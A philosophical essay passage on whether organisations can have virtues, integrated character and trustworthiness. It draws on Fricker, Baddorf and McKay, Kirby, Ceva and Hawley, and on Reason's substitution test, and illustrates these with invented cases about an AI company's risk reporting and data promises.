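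The Byerlys argue that a group's virtue is more than its members' traits, because a team can stay cautious while its members change. Suppose a research team did not exaggerate its discovery. It would still have refrained if one of the researchers, Bob, had been replaced, but it might well have exaggerated if the team had not been cautious. The team's caution therefore explains its restraint better than any facts about Bob and his present colleagues. This argument shows that the team's caution does not depend on these particular people, but not that the team could be cautious without any cautious members, since everyone who joins may be cautious too.

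The Byerlys have a simpler way to show that groups can have virtues their members lack. They look for virtues that no individual could have. One is self-regulation, a group's disposition to enforce its own standards on its members. Another is solidarity, the members' disposition to sympathise and unite with each other. An individual may be self-disciplined or caring, but has no members to regulate or unite. Self-regulation is important in a company whose promises depend on thousands of employees.

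### Imitating a person's virtue

Baddorf and McKay hold that groups have no minds but can have dispositions similar enough to a person's virtues to count as virtues. Such a disposition must be reasonably stable, and broad enough that the group does not act generously in one case and meanly in another just like it. It must also serve the same function as the human virtue. Bravery, for example, helps a person judge correctly what to do in danger and carry it out, and an organisation's procedures can help it do the same.

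Finally, it must resemble the human virtue in what it is about. A compassionate person is concerned about other people's welfare, and it would be odd to admire a charity's compassion while denying that the charity cared about the vulnerable. Baddorf and McKay think a group can have something like this concern without beliefs or feelings. For example, a government's official position on immigration can have the same content as a citizen's opinion. Their evidence, much like List's, is that treating an organisation as caring about something helps explain and predict what it does.

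Baddorf and McKay's main example adapts a case by Kendy Hess. Everyone at a company called ACME is committed to protecting the environment. The company decides to make steel additives, and one employee asks several departments for proposals. Another picks one and changes it to save money. Others then alter it to make materials easier to handle, improve efficiency, reduce workers' exposure to chemicals, use chemicals that are available nationally, and cut costs again. Each change is sensible by itself, but together they produce a factory that continually pollutes a river. No employee could easily have foreseen this. Baddorf and McKay nevertheless call ACME environmentally careless, because the way it makes decisions doesn't account for environmental effects that aren't obvious.

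One could object that ACME was merely unlucky, since a single different change might have saved the river. They reply that careless drivers are still careless, even though most get home safely on any given trip. They also consider the reverse case, in which employees are indifferent to the environment but carefully follow a company policy of finding and correcting environmental problems. They judge that this company would be virtuous. Fricker's account cannot explain that verdict, because the employees have never jointly committed to caring for the environment.

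ACME is a better counterexample than the dramatics society. The committee members who would privately welcome the society's closure still care about the society in their role, so the committee's concern can still be traced to theirs. ACME's employees care about the environment both at home and at work, but the company is still careless about it.

Baddorf and McKay also return to the prejudiced jury. They accept that a jury which is fair by luck has no virtue. But if the legal system reliably picks jurors whose backgrounds and biases are varied enough to cancel out, the fair verdict is no accident, and they count it as the result of a collective virtue, though perhaps one that belongs to the legal system. They add that this could be true even if nobody designed the system that way. Without a designer, however, it is hard to see who or what was responding to the demands of fairness, which was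 Fricker's reason for giving the jury no credit.

A system that relies on prejudiced jurors is also poorly designed. Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives* explains that good adversarial systems give different tasks to people with different habits of mind. Closed-mindedness can be useful in some roles, but jurors, voters and editors turn the arguments into a result, so they should be open-minded enough to limit the effects of bias on all sides. According to Daily Nous' *Some Virtues Become Vices When Too Many People Possess Them* (2024), philosophers call individual vices that benefit a group "mandevillian virtues", after Bernard Mandeville, who wrote about the public benefits of private vices. A barrister's stubbornness may be one of these, but it isn't enough to make a court just.

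### Can structure alone make a good organisation?

If a carefully followed policy can make a company of indifferent people virtuous, the people may seem not to matter. Peter French came close to this view in 1995, suggesting that the way corporations are constituted would probably make them more capable than humans of consistent and dependable ethical behaviour. In *Group Character*, De Rooij (2022) defends the related view that an organisation has a virtue when it is organised so that it functions as a virtuous agent would.

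De Rooij reached this view partly because joint commitment seemed too quick a route to virtue. In an invented case, the executives of a tobacco company have spent decades spreading half-truths about smoking. The company's reputation is hurting profits, so they rename it Honest Tobacco. A public relations firm has warned them that customers will see through a purely financial motive, so they jointly commit the company to honesty for its own sake, although each privately agrees only for the money. If the company reliably does whatever it commits itself to, Fricker's account seems to imply that it becomes honest as soon as the executives agree. De Rooij thinks virtues normally take time and practice to acquire, and that people praise them partly because they reflect a history of good choices. The executives could also drop honesty as easily as they adopted it, if they all agreed to.

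A strong structure could make the new policy harder to drop, but it could not supply the missing history. De Rooij compares the case to a machine that instantly gives someone the habits of a good person. That person might behave perfectly from then on, but would deserve less praise for it than someone who had learned to be good.

The bigger problem for the view that structure alone fixes character is that two companies with identical rules can behave quite differently. Staff at one may read every item on a release form, while staff at the other tick the boxes unread. Defenders of the view could count habits as part of the structure, as de Rooij does in giving organisational routines a role. This makes the view much more plausible, but it also makes character depend on how people behave. Even in the reversed ACME case, employees have to follow the policy carefully.

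### Cordell's dilemma

Sean Cordell argued in 2017 that none of this shows that groups have virtues. In his view, a supposed group virtue either consists of traits that members have in their roles or is a useful arrangement that is not a virtue.

He makes the first point against Fricker. She shows that the dramatics committee's devotion is not the sum of what its members feel as private people. But each member is also devoted as a committee member, and the committee's devotion may be nothing more than theirs. It does not help her case that their commitment is about something social, since a relay runner's commitment to team spirit requires a team but is still the runner's own.

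Cordell's other point concerns Donald Beggs's example of a quilting group. Its members, elderly middle-class women, start raising money for people with AIDS in the inner city when they could have supported an expensive hospice nearby. This becomes their normal practice, and Beggs says that the group has acquired the virtue of "radical tolerance" even if none of the women has become more tolerant. The trait does belong to the group here, but Cordell denies that it is a virtue, because a virtuous agent must at least be able to see the value of acting that way, and a practice cannot value anything. One could reply that a virtue is simply a trait that tends to do good, but rules and procedures can do good too, so the group would no longer need to be an agent to have a virtue.

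Baddorf and McKay answer with a scale that runs from merely useful qualities, like the sharpness of a knife, to the virtues of people who can reflect on what is valuable. They place organisations well towards the human end because an organisation, unlike a knife, can have policies that are about danger or need and that guide what it does. They also suggest that an organisation might reflect through its members. An employee who considers whether the company's openness is worth preserving could be doing the company's reflecting, while its bylaws, computer systems and other staff supply the rest of the virtue. Cordell could reply that the reflection still belongs to the employee. Baddorf and McKay more or less accept this, since they think the organisation would be borrowing a human mind.

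ACME shows that the first half of the dilemma does not cover every case, because the company is careless but its employees, in their roles, are not. Cordell can still use the second half and say that ACME only has a bad procedure. The dispute is then about whether calling the company careless adds anything to that description.

Baddorf and McKay think it does. They argue that it makes sense of people's admiration and disdain for organisations, and that it also affects what members do. They say that members are more motivated by learning that their organisation is virtuous than by learning that it has some beneficial features, and they cite research suggesting that this makes employees more willing to identify with their employer. But this shows only that the belief is useful, and a false belief could inspire employees just as much. Their point about design is stronger. Many combinations of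 people and rules could make a research group open-minded, so its members do better to decide first what kind of group they want and then look for a combination that works.

Treating vices as dispositions gives another reason to call a company careless. A list of the bad decisions behind one factory explains the pollution of one river. Calling ACME careless about the environment also implies that its next factory is likely to cause damage, perhaps through quite different decisions. Cordell's approach is better for repairing the company, however. In his example of a group accused of sexism, anyone who wants to end the sexism has to find out which rules are sexist, who defends them, who knowingly ignores them and who resists. They can't learn any of this from the general accusation.

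### Responsible for what, or just responsible?

Most accounts of collective responsibility are about whether a group is responsible for a particular act or outcome. In *Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* (2022), Mandi Astola points out that traditional accounts require the group to have joint knowledge, actions and intentions. Disorganised groups often lack these, yet they cause some of the problems that people most want to hold someone responsible for. Astola proposes asking instead whether the group is responsible or irresponsible in character, as a person can be.

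Suppose an AI company's sales, research and safety staff rarely speak to each other, and a model goes on sale without a warning that everyone assumed somebody else had written. It may be impossible to show that the company jointly decided to omit the warning, but it is much easier to show that the company is irresponsible if it regularly leaves such things to chance. The proposal does not settle who should compensate a customer, which still depends on what happened and who caused it. It is also open to Cordell's objection, because a group without shared intentions has an especially weak claim to be an agent with a character.

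### Is this company candid about risk?

In another invented case, an AI company publishes a report on the risks of each new model. In the first year, testers find that a model can be talked into helping someone break into an office network, and they write a frank page about it. A security reviewer removes details that would help attackers, a lawyer softens the wording, an editor shortens the page and the web team moves what remains to an appendix. They are all honest, have decent reasons and believe readers will still get the warning, but hardly any do. The same thing happens with every model that year.

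In the second year, a new rule requires the company to print the testers' page exactly as they wrote it, unless the board publishes its reasons for a change. Most of the staff would prefer to hide bad results, but they accept the rule as part of the job, and the reports are complete. In the third year, new management drops the rule. The sales team now plays down every risk, while the research team exaggerates them all in the hope of a bigger budget. The two teams write the reports together, and the reports happen to be accurate.

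| Account | Year 1: honest staff, lost warnings | Year 2: reluctant staff, strict rule | Year 3: opposite biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | Candid | Not candid | Not candid |
| Fricker | Not candid | Candid, if nobody is a stowaway | Not candid |
| Konzelmann Ziv | Not candid | Not candid | Not candid |
| Byerly and Byerly, judging by members' dispositions | Candid to some degree | Candid to a large degree | Not candid |
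| Baddorf and McKay | Not candid | Candid, if the disposition is broad and stable | Candid only if the biases reliably cancel |
| Structure alone | Not candid | Candid | Candid only if the structure keeps the teams balanced |
| Cordell | Honest staff, bad procedure | Good rule, staff honest in their roles | At most a useful arrangement |

In the first year, the simple summative account is the least helpful to a customer, because the customer needed the warning and did not get it. The Byerlys' second definition has a milder form of the same problem, because it counts the staff's willingness to warn people even though the editing always stops the warnings from reaching them. Their first definition, which is based on what the company itself is disposed to do, leads to the opposite verdict.

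The third year's reports were as accurate as the second year's, but most of the accounts rightly give the company no credit for them. If the research team gets its bigger budget and stops exaggerating, the next report will understate the risks.

The second year is the most contentious. Fricker can call the company candid because she treats honesty as a matter of skill. Someone who thinks candour requires a good motive would also ask why the staff follow the rule. Konzelmann Ziv would say that the company is only doing what its own rules demand. Suppose the staff then discover a dangerous flaw in an old model that the company no longer sells, and no rule requires them to tell anyone. If the company warns its former customers anyway, it has done more than its duty, which is what Konzelmann Ziv looks for. The warning would also help to persuade Baddorf and McKay, because it would show that the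 company's candour is broad enough to include risks the rule does not cover. If the company keeps quiet, the full reports of the second year are evidence of little more than a good rule.

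## When is an organisation's character integrated, and does trust depend on it?

A company can publish frank reports about the risks of its products and still mislead its staff about their pay. Both habits may last, so the reports alone do not give a customer enough evidence to conclude that the company is honest in general. An organisation's character is integrated only if it holds across units, over time and under pressure, and it can hold in one of these ways without the others.

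Integration across units means that departments and branches act on the same standards. A bank lacks it if its mortgage staff explain every fee and its insurance staff hide theirs. Integration over time means that the standards outlast the people and events that prompted them. A hospital lacks it if staff wash their hands carefully for six months after an outbreak and then gradually stop, even if every ward behaved alike throughout. Integration under pressure means that the organisation keeps to its standards when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A newspaper lacks it if it checks every story except those a rival is about to print.

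The fit between dispositions matters because a bad trait can disable a good one. In the comments on his Practical Ethics post, Roger Crisp explains why Aristotle thought that anyone who truly has one virtue must have them all. A generous coward will give money freely until he fears that people will laugh at him. Likewise, staff who are candid but afraid of their company's chief executive will report every risk except those in the chief executive's favourite product.

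### Five units and one promise

Suppose an AI company promises a hospital that it will never train its models on patients' records. Five units handle the records: engineering, research, security, customer support and billing. The company keeps its promise only if all five units keep it. If each does so in 95% of months, and a lapse in one unit has nothing to do with lapses in the others, the company keeps its promise in

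0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

or 77% of months. Every unit's manager can truthfully report a good record, but there is a breach in nearly one month out of four. If the months are independent too, the chance of a whole year without a breach is less than 5%.

The figure changes if lapses are connected. The company would keep its promise 95% of the time if all five units always lapsed in the same months, but only 75% of the time if no two ever lapsed together. Pressure tends to make lapses coincide, because a deadline affects everyone at once. Suppose the company launches a new model in two months of the year, and each unit keeps the promise in 99% of ordinary months but only 75% of launch months, when staff are in a hurry.

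| | Ordinary month | Launch month | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit keeps the promise | 99% | 75% | 95% |
| All five units keep it | 95% | 24% | 83% |

Each unit still averages 95%, and the company's yearly average is better than before. But an auditor who looked only at averages would miss that in a launch month the company breaks its promise about three times out of four.

In the simpler case, the company could raise every unit to 99% in all months, which would bring the joint figure to 95%. It could also have the units check each other. If colleagues in other units caught half of each unit's lapses before anyone used the records, the joint figure would rise from 77% to 88%. Careful people working separately cannot provide this second improvement, because it depends on how the company connects them.

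### Purpose, powers and promises

Kirby sets out the standards that the units of a public institution, such as a ministry or a library, should share. He starts from personal integrity, which requires at least that a person's beliefs agree with each other and with what she does. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Kirby doesn't try to settle this, but he uses the tests they apply to each other's accounts. An account of integrity has to explain why acting with integrity is normally permissible, why it deserves praise, why it is a virtue and why it gives other people a rational basis for trust.

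He concludes that a public institution has integrity if it is robustly disposed to pursue its purpose efficiently, to stay within its legitimate powers and to keep its commitments. An institution can pursue its purpose efficiently and still fail, so an institute that works well for decades on a disease that turns out to be incurable has not lacked integrity.

A person can have integrity without any overall purpose in life, so Kirby needs to explain why an institution cannot. The sociologist Philip Selznick thought that an institution gets its identity from its "distinctive competence", and that its integrity consists in organising its members' attitudes and decisions around that competence. Kirby objects that most institutions' purposes are vague and disputed, so their identities would be too. On Selznick's view, an institution also could never change its purpose without losing its integrity,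 which seems wrong.

Kirby's own argument is more practical. People in different units have to interpret their rules, and they will sometimes disagree. In the invented company, the research unit might think that testing a finished model on patients' records does not count as "training", while the security unit thinks it does. If they share a reasonably clear purpose, such as protecting patients, both units can settle the question the same way. Kirby thinks such a purpose is the only robust way to keep a whole institution consistent.

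Purpose, powers and promises can conflict, and Kirby ranks them. An institution must not exceed its legitimate powers even to keep a promise, but it should normally keep a promise even if breaking it would serve its purpose better. Suppose a health ministry has promised a town a clinic and then finds that the money would save more lives elsewhere. It should still build the clinic, because the town could not have checked whether the promise suited the ministry's plans, and the ministry can bear the consequences of its mistake more easily than the town can. An institution with high integrity rarely faces this choice, because it avoids making promises that conflict with its purpose.

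A company that describes its mission as more important than ordinary business has this order backwards if it drops a promised safety test because an early launch would serve the mission. Kirby's account does not fully apply to companies, because he explains legitimacy through the right to rule, which ministries have and companies do not. For a company, the nearest equivalent is probably a duty to respect the law and other people's rights.

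### The official and the institution

Kirby defines public integrity for institutions first and then for officials. Most writers start with officials and turn to institutions later, if at all. He argues that a list of minimum rules cannot capture an official's integrity. A police recruit, for example, may bravely refuse bribes in a corrupt force and still be lazy, obstructive and unhelpful in ways that no rule forbids.

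General ideals such as "act in the public interest" do not work either. Kirby imagines a tax official who believes, correctly, that her minister's new exemption is unjust. She cannot lawfully refuse to carry it out, but she can work slowly, move staff to other tasks and let a colleague's mistake go uncorrected. All this serves the public interest and breaks no rule. Kirby thinks the official's conduct is inconsistent with her role, though it would be fine for a campaigner outside the ministry to obstruct the policy by lawful means.

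Good conduct in a role depends on what the whole institution is supposed to do, just as what we should want from a footballer depends on what we should want from the team. An official therefore has integrity if she is robustly disposed to support her institution's integrity, within her duties and as well as she can. But if the institution acts illegitimately, she supports its integrity by protesting, resigning, informing outsiders or even subverting its work.

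The argument assumes that integrity is the right ideal for institutions as well as for people, an assumption Kirby admits he has not fully defended. But it gives him a useful way to describe how institutions go wrong. In "institutional inconsistency", an institution's parts begin to act in conflicting ways, as when two units interpret the same promise differently. "Mission drift" is a gradual loss of purpose that need not serve anyone's private interest. "Duplicity" is making commitments the institution does not intend to keep. Kirby treats corruption as only one way to lack integrity, so an institution that gets rid of it may still lack integrity.

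### Colleagues who can count on each other

A common purpose has little effect if staff do not expect their colleagues to act on it. In *Endogenous institutional trustworthiness*, Ceva, Bocchiola and Martino (2026) ask when officials can justifiably trust that their combined work will keep the institution functioning, whereas most discussions of trust in institutions are about why citizens have lost it. For this trust to be justified, they argue, officials must jointly fulfil two commitments: to hold each other accountable for how they use the powers of their posts, and to share responsibility for what the institution does.

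In an invented benefits office, one clerk checks applicants' identities, another assesses their needs and a third makes the payments. If the first clerk approves everyone without checking, the payments clerk will pay fraudsters even if she does her own job perfectly. *Endogenous Institutional Trustworthiness* (Bocchiola, Ceva and Martino, 2022), a talk that presented an earlier version of the argument, makes this dependence central. When one official fails, the others risk failing in their own roles. This gives officials who understand it a reason to trust and answer to each other, even if they are not friends.

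Ceva (2021), in *Endogenous Institutional Trustworthiness*, uses accountability to mean that officials should be able to justify how they use a power by showing that their reasons fit the terms on which they hold it. The identity clerk could not justify waving applicants through by pointing to a long queue, since the office gave her the power to approve identities so that she would check them. Ceva (2026), in *Institutional Accountability*, separates two ways of holding people to account. One is "answerability", which works through oversight and possible sanctions, as when a manager audits the clerk's files. The other is "addressability", in which colleagues give each other reasons as joint authors of what the institution does, as when the payments clerk asks her why so many files lack a photograph.

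Ceva and Ferretti (2026), in *Office Accountability The Open Texture of Public Institutional Normativity*, argue that officials who explain themselves to one another also help to specify, revise and correct the principles they work by. Kirby would have the research and security units consult the company's purpose, but Ceva and Ferretti would expect them to work out part of that purpose by arguing about the records. The two proposals fit together fairly well, since people need some idea of the purpose to argue about it.

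Colleagues can also trust each other too much. Kirby, Kirton and Crean (2018), in *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?*, note that institutions often become untrustworthy through excessive trust between wrongdoers and those who should be supervising them. An outsider would be foolish to trust a close-knit group of police officers who rely on each other's silence. Ceva and her co-authors can reply that such officers could not justify their silence by the terms of their office. The reply is sound, but it means that good relations among staff are evidence of trustworthiness only if staff challenge one another. The theory is about public officials, though people in companies depend on each other's work in much the same way.

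### Is reliability enough?

In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley doubted that we need to distinguish trusting a group from merely relying on it, although Kirby built his account on her earlier theory of trustworthiness.

Hawley thought that the distinction matters for individuals because nobody can demand that other people be reliable in every convenient way. If a headteacher always lets noisy children out at noon, a neighbour may use the noise as a reminder to have lunch, but the headteacher does not betray the neighbour by keeping the children in one day. Calling people "untrustworthy" means that they were unreliable when they owed it to others to be reliable. Public institutions are different, Hawley argued, because people can require them to be reliable in whatever ways matter.

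She also thought that people angry at a group could better direct their anger at the individuals responsible, even without knowing who they are. A householder can resent whoever sprayed graffiti on the front door, and readers of a misleading report can resent the unknown people who produced it. Hawley compared a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. The people who design, run and maintain the machine are responsible for making it accurate, but the machine has not given its word. She offered these arguments tentatively, as a reason to put the burden of proof on those who think groups can be trustworthy.

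Kirby cites his 2018 paper with Andrew Kirton and Aisling Crean as support for the opposite view. In it, they call a corporation trustworthy if it is robustly disposed to keep its commitments and gives others rational grounds to rely on it. A company can make a commitment explicitly, by a promise or contract, or implicitly, as when it invites people to store private data on its servers. The people it is committed to can then demand an apology or compensation. This explains how a company can owe something, but it does not show that blaming the company adds anything to blaming its staff.

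Their example of the LIBOR scandal comes closer. Several banks had committed to accurately reporting the interest rates at which banks lent to each other. But individual rate-setters colluded with traders who stood to gain from false figures. Management did not order this, but managers had designed the weak internal checks that allowed it. The banks' commitment failed because of how staff, incentives and checks interacted.

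*Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) is the most direct reply to Hawley. In Bennett's view, relying on an organisation requires only a confident prediction of what it will do, while trusting it also requires confidence that it will be moved by its commitments, understand them and respond to reasons for acting on them. A corrupt politician, for example, may rely on watchdogs being incompetent, but it would be odd to say he trusts them. Someone who disapproves of profit-driven drug companies may still rely on them to develop a vaccine quickly.

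Bennett denies that trust in an institution is really confidence in its staff. People can go on trusting an institution after its staff change, or without knowing who runs it. They can also think highly of everyone who works there and still expect the institution's dysfunction to prevent them from doing their jobs well. Hawley could accept both observations but say that they concern reliability, and that a badly run hospital with excellent nurses is simply unreliable.

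If vaccines become unprofitable, a drug company that makes them only for profit will stop, whereas one committed to supplying them has a reason to continue. Hawley could call the second company reliable over a wider range of circumstances. Both sides would then want the same thing from it, whatever they called it. The dispute about betrayal would matter less to customers than the range of circumstances in which the company keeps its word.

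So the more someone trusts the organisation to do, the more integrated its character needs to be. A hospital that trusts the AI company only to send correct invoices needs the billing unit to be dependable. If it trusts the company with patients' records, it needs all five units to be dependable, including during launches. If it trusts the company to deal properly with dangers nobody has yet foreseen, no past record covers the case exactly, so the hospital has to assume that the company's good conduct elsewhere comes from dispositions that extend to new problems.

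### The need to make money

Businesses have a particular difficulty keeping their word under pressure. In *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Leeds, Clark (2024) argues that people are vulnerable to businesses mainly because they rely on them. Anyone who offers their own reliability as a reason for someone else to act takes on an obligation to make it a good reason. If the AI company encourages the hospital to plan its night shifts around a model, it must make sure the model runs at night. A trustworthy business recognises such obligations, gives them proper weight and acts on them.

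Clark thinks organisations can do this. On his account, an organisation exists when people offer each other their reliability in following a shared structure for making decisions. A business is an organisation that needs a financial surplus to survive and distributes that surplus to its members. It is therefore bound to give economic reasons heavy weight, and it will often put them ahead of what it owes to those who rely on it.

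Clark sees no philosophical reason why this must always happen. To avoid it, a business would have to take much more seriously how vulnerable it makes people by inviting them to rely on it. It would also have to make this outlook difficult to change, and its investors would have to accept the consequences. He suspects that some businesses are trustworthy, but that the large and powerful ones whose trustworthiness matters most are unlikely to be. He concludes that if people will not reform such businesses, governments should stop basing regulation on trust.

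Kirby and colleagues deny that corporations have a general duty to be trustworthy, because customers in a fair market may reasonably prefer a cheaper and less dependable supplier. The duty arises in particular circumstances, such as when a corporation has great market or political power, or when people have no choice about dealing with it. A hospital with only one possible AI supplier would have a stronger claim to a trustworthy supplier than a hospital that could choose between twenty equally good ones.

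### Why integration is rare

Selznick had seen an organisation's character change under outside influence. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency set up in the 1930s to develop a poor river valley, won the local support it needed to survive by giving the region's agricultural colleges a large part in its farm programmes. The colleges and their allies then gained influence over the agency's other policies, and it gave up part of its purpose when it retreated from its plan to keep land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

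Alasdair MacIntyre thought that threats to good work also come from inside organisations. In *After Virtue* (1981), he distinguished practices, such as chess, medicine and physics, from the institutions that support them, such as chess clubs, hospitals and laboratories. A practice has goods that people can achieve only by doing it well. A child who plays chess just to win sweets has every reason to cheat, but once she enjoys playing well, cheating would deprive her of what she enjoys. Institutions deal in money, power and status, which people can also get in other ways. Practices need institutions to last, but the institutions' concern with these rewards constantly threatens to corrupt the practices. MacIntyre held that only people with virtues such as justice, courage and truthfulness can resist this.

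Testing a model for dangers resembles a practice in MacIntyre's sense, because skilled testers care about finding flaws that others have missed. The company pays for their computers and decides what happens to their findings. MacIntyre's view implies that good procedures will not protect the testers' work for long without some courageous people. It does not imply that every institution becomes corrupt, and institutions can also protect a practice, for instance by giving testers secure budgets.

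An organisation may also have reasons to let its work differ from its policies. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because society expects them and having them brings support and respectability, whether or not they help with the work. When these procedures contradict each other or get in the way, managers tend to keep them as official policy, let staff do the job differently and avoid inspecting the results closely. Sociologists call the lasting gap between policy and practice decoupling. For example, a company may adopt a forty-item safety checklist because its customers expect one, and its staff may tick the last ten items without reading them, though nobody planned to deceive the customers.

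James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) found that some large American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, which investors like, and then did not carry them out. This was more common where top executives had more power over their boards. Closing such a gap between what an organisation says and what it does can be painful. Tim Hallett (2010) studied an American primary school whose new head began to enforce accountability rules that had existed mostly on paper, and found that teachers experienced the change as turmoil.

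The Swedish scholar Nils Brunsson went further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that organisations face groups with incompatible demands and can satisfy some through what they say, others through what they decide and others through what they do. A city council might please environmentalists with a climate plan and motorists with a new road. On this view, strong words can make the opposite action easier, because they calm people who would otherwise object. Brunsson thought such hypocrisy useful, since an organisation that acted consistently on one group's demands might lose the support of all the others. But for someone who relies on the climate plan, it is the opposite of integrity.

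The theories of decoupling and hypocrisy show that a written policy can be weak evidence of an organisation's conduct, particularly where outsiders reward it for writing the policy and nobody inspects the work. Both theories describe tendencies, so they do not show that every policy is written for appearances.

Some philosophers doubt that even individuals have integrated characters. Gilbert Harman and John Doris developed this situationist objection from experiments in social psychology. In the best-known one, John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students to another building to give a short talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students told they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with only 10% of those who were running late. Doris concluded in *Lack of Character*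 (2002) that people mostly have narrow traits, such as honesty in one kind of situation, and few broad ones, such as honesty in general.

If one person's compassion can depend on whether they are early, it seems optimistic to expect consistency from five thousand people. But the experiment had only forty participants and observed each of them once. Even when people differ reliably on average, one act is a poor predictor of another, just as one match is weak evidence of which football team is better. Defenders of virtue add that they always thought virtue was rare.

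The objection may also be weaker against organisations than against individuals. The students could not change their schedule, whereas a company can often change the situations its staff work in. If hurry makes people careless, the company can wait until testers have finished before setting a launch date. A company that does this consistently has a broader disposition to be careful than its staff have by themselves, though its managers must still resist shortening the tests when they are in a hurry.

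### When unity is dangerous

An organisation can be integrated and uniformly bad. Hawley mentions propaganda outfits and lobbying groups in which everyone does their job well and the group steadily produces falsehoods. Kirby would deny that such a group has integrity if its purpose or methods are illegitimate, but withholding the word does not make the group less effective. A criminal gang is more dangerous if its members get along, keep its secrets and turn up on time. Crisp accordingly counts being reliable when one shouldn't be as a vice, and thinks that a train robber who failed to turn up for the robbery would have been better in one respect.

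Uniformity makes it easier for an organisation's units to keep a promise, but too much agreement can hide mistakes, even in a good organisation. Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they have the same training, read the same summary and defer to the same manager, they may make the same errors, and all three could miss the flaw as often as 20% of the time.

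Dissent inside an organisation protects outsiders in a similar way. The Integrity Project's *Institutions & Integrity* suggests that a sound institution may need to make people interchangeable, so that no one's personal weakness can undermine it, but that this may be impossible to reconcile with fostering personal integrity. An engineer can do little to stop a reckless launch if the company can immediately replace them with someone more compliant.

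Kirby distinguishes the tax official, who secretly obstructs a policy that her minister had the right to choose, from the whistleblower, who opposes an institution that has exceeded its rights. People inside an organisation will often disagree about which case they are in, so it needs a way of hearing objections before anyone resorts to sabotage. An organisation can be integrated in its standards even when its members disagree. Two units may argue fiercely about whether a model is dangerous, provided that both accept that nobody releases it until the argument is settled.

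### What outsiders can look for

Most outsiders cannot see an organisation's internal checks, and Kirby and colleagues point out that its record of keeping commitments is often the only evidence outsiders have. A company that pays a contractor on time may be doing so only because the contractor could otherwise sue. Keeping a commitment that no one can enforce is better evidence, especially if the company never spelled it out. Keeping a public promise is also stronger evidence when doing so is against the company's interests. For AI companies, the relevant promises are their written safety policies.

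Integration across units is easiest to see when a warning has to pass from one unit to another. According to Kirby and colleagues, American employees of the car-parts maker Takata reported concerns about the safety of airbags from its Japanese plants, and the company did not follow them up. The mining company BHP, by contrast, had a system in which an alert about an employee in danger at one site directed staff elsewhere to help. A visitor can also ask several units the same question separately, such as whether testing a model on patients' records counts as training. Different answers suggest that a promise not to train on those records means different things in different parts of the company.

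The best evidence of integration over time is a standard that is still followed after the person who introduced it has left. Similarly, if a company can show what it changed after a complaint three years ago, and staff who have joined since then follow the new practice and can explain it, the change has probably lasted. Ceva's work suggests asking staff why they made their decisions as well as which rules they followed. Ceva cautions that people can assess an institution's rules from outside but can see how officials use their powers mainly from within. An inspector who reads only the policies may therefore miss the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

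Pressure is the hardest condition to observe because it is occasional. In the patients' records example, each unit kept the promise in only 75% of launch months. An inspector who watched one unit through both of the year's launches would see no lapses 56% of the time. If she watched all five units, and their lapses within a launch month were independent, she would see none only about 6% of the time.

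## How can a systemic failure be told from an individual lapse?

An inspector who catches a company breaking its promise still has to work out why it happened. The release manager who ticked the box for the skipped weapons test may have been unusual, or nearly anyone in the job might have done the same. Investigators, statisticians and courts have several ways to tell these cases apart. Most compare what happened with what would have happened in different circumstances, and they tend to go wrong when the investigator picks a poor comparison.

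### Would someone else have done the same?

Under British nursing guidance, employers consider whether someone with similar qualifications and experience would have acted in the same way. This is known as the substitution test. It comes from the aviation specialist Neil Johnston, who wanted investigators to judge by how things looked at the time. He thought that if a substitute would probably have done the same, blaming the person only hides faults in the system. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, suggests also asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure of not making the same mistake.

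Reason put the test inside a decision tree for judging how far someone is to blame. The investigator works through it separately for each unsafe act that contributed to an accident:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is probably a crime such as sabotage.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs that impair performance? If so, they are highly culpable, though less so if they had a medical reason.
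3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may be reckless. Otherwise the system induced it.
4. Would a comparable person have made the same error? If not, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience. Such gaps make the error largely blameless. Without them, it may be negligent.
5. If a comparable person would have made the same error, does this person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests retraining or a different job.

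The release manager's case depends largely on step 3. If the manager knew that nobody had run the weapons test, they deliberately broke a procedure. The form was poor, since it had no space to record a missing result, but the manager could have left the box blank, so the violation looks reckless. If the manager ticked the last ten boxes without reading them, as everyone there does, they were following a habit, and the investigator moves on to step 4. Reason thought that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless, though he based this figure on experience rather than a count.

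A person can fail the substitution test even when the system was at fault. In 1988 a technician's faulty signal wiring contributed to a train crash at Clapham Junction in London. A properly trained technician would probably have done the job correctly. This one worked hard, but he was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits because nobody had trained or supervised him adequately. The inquiry traced the underlying problem to the system. Reason's tree includes the question about training to account for cases like this.

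People can also pass the test even when they did something wrong. If every officer in a customs post takes bribes, and any new officer would soon do the same, the corruption is systemic, but each officer still chose to take the money. The test is therefore more useful for predicting whether a failure will recur than for deciding who deserves blame.

The answer is also usually a guess. Colleagues who know how badly things turned out may think the danger was more obvious than it was, while friends may be too forgiving. The company could get a better answer by giving the same form to ten other managers on a busy evening, with one test missing, and counting how many tick the box.

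### The same failure with different people

If a failure recurs after an organisation changes its staff, the cause probably lies in something that stayed the same. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, argues that when different people keep having the same kind of accident, the workplace or the wider system must be part of the cause. He adds that the pattern does not occur every time, so bad conditions alone may not fully explain it.

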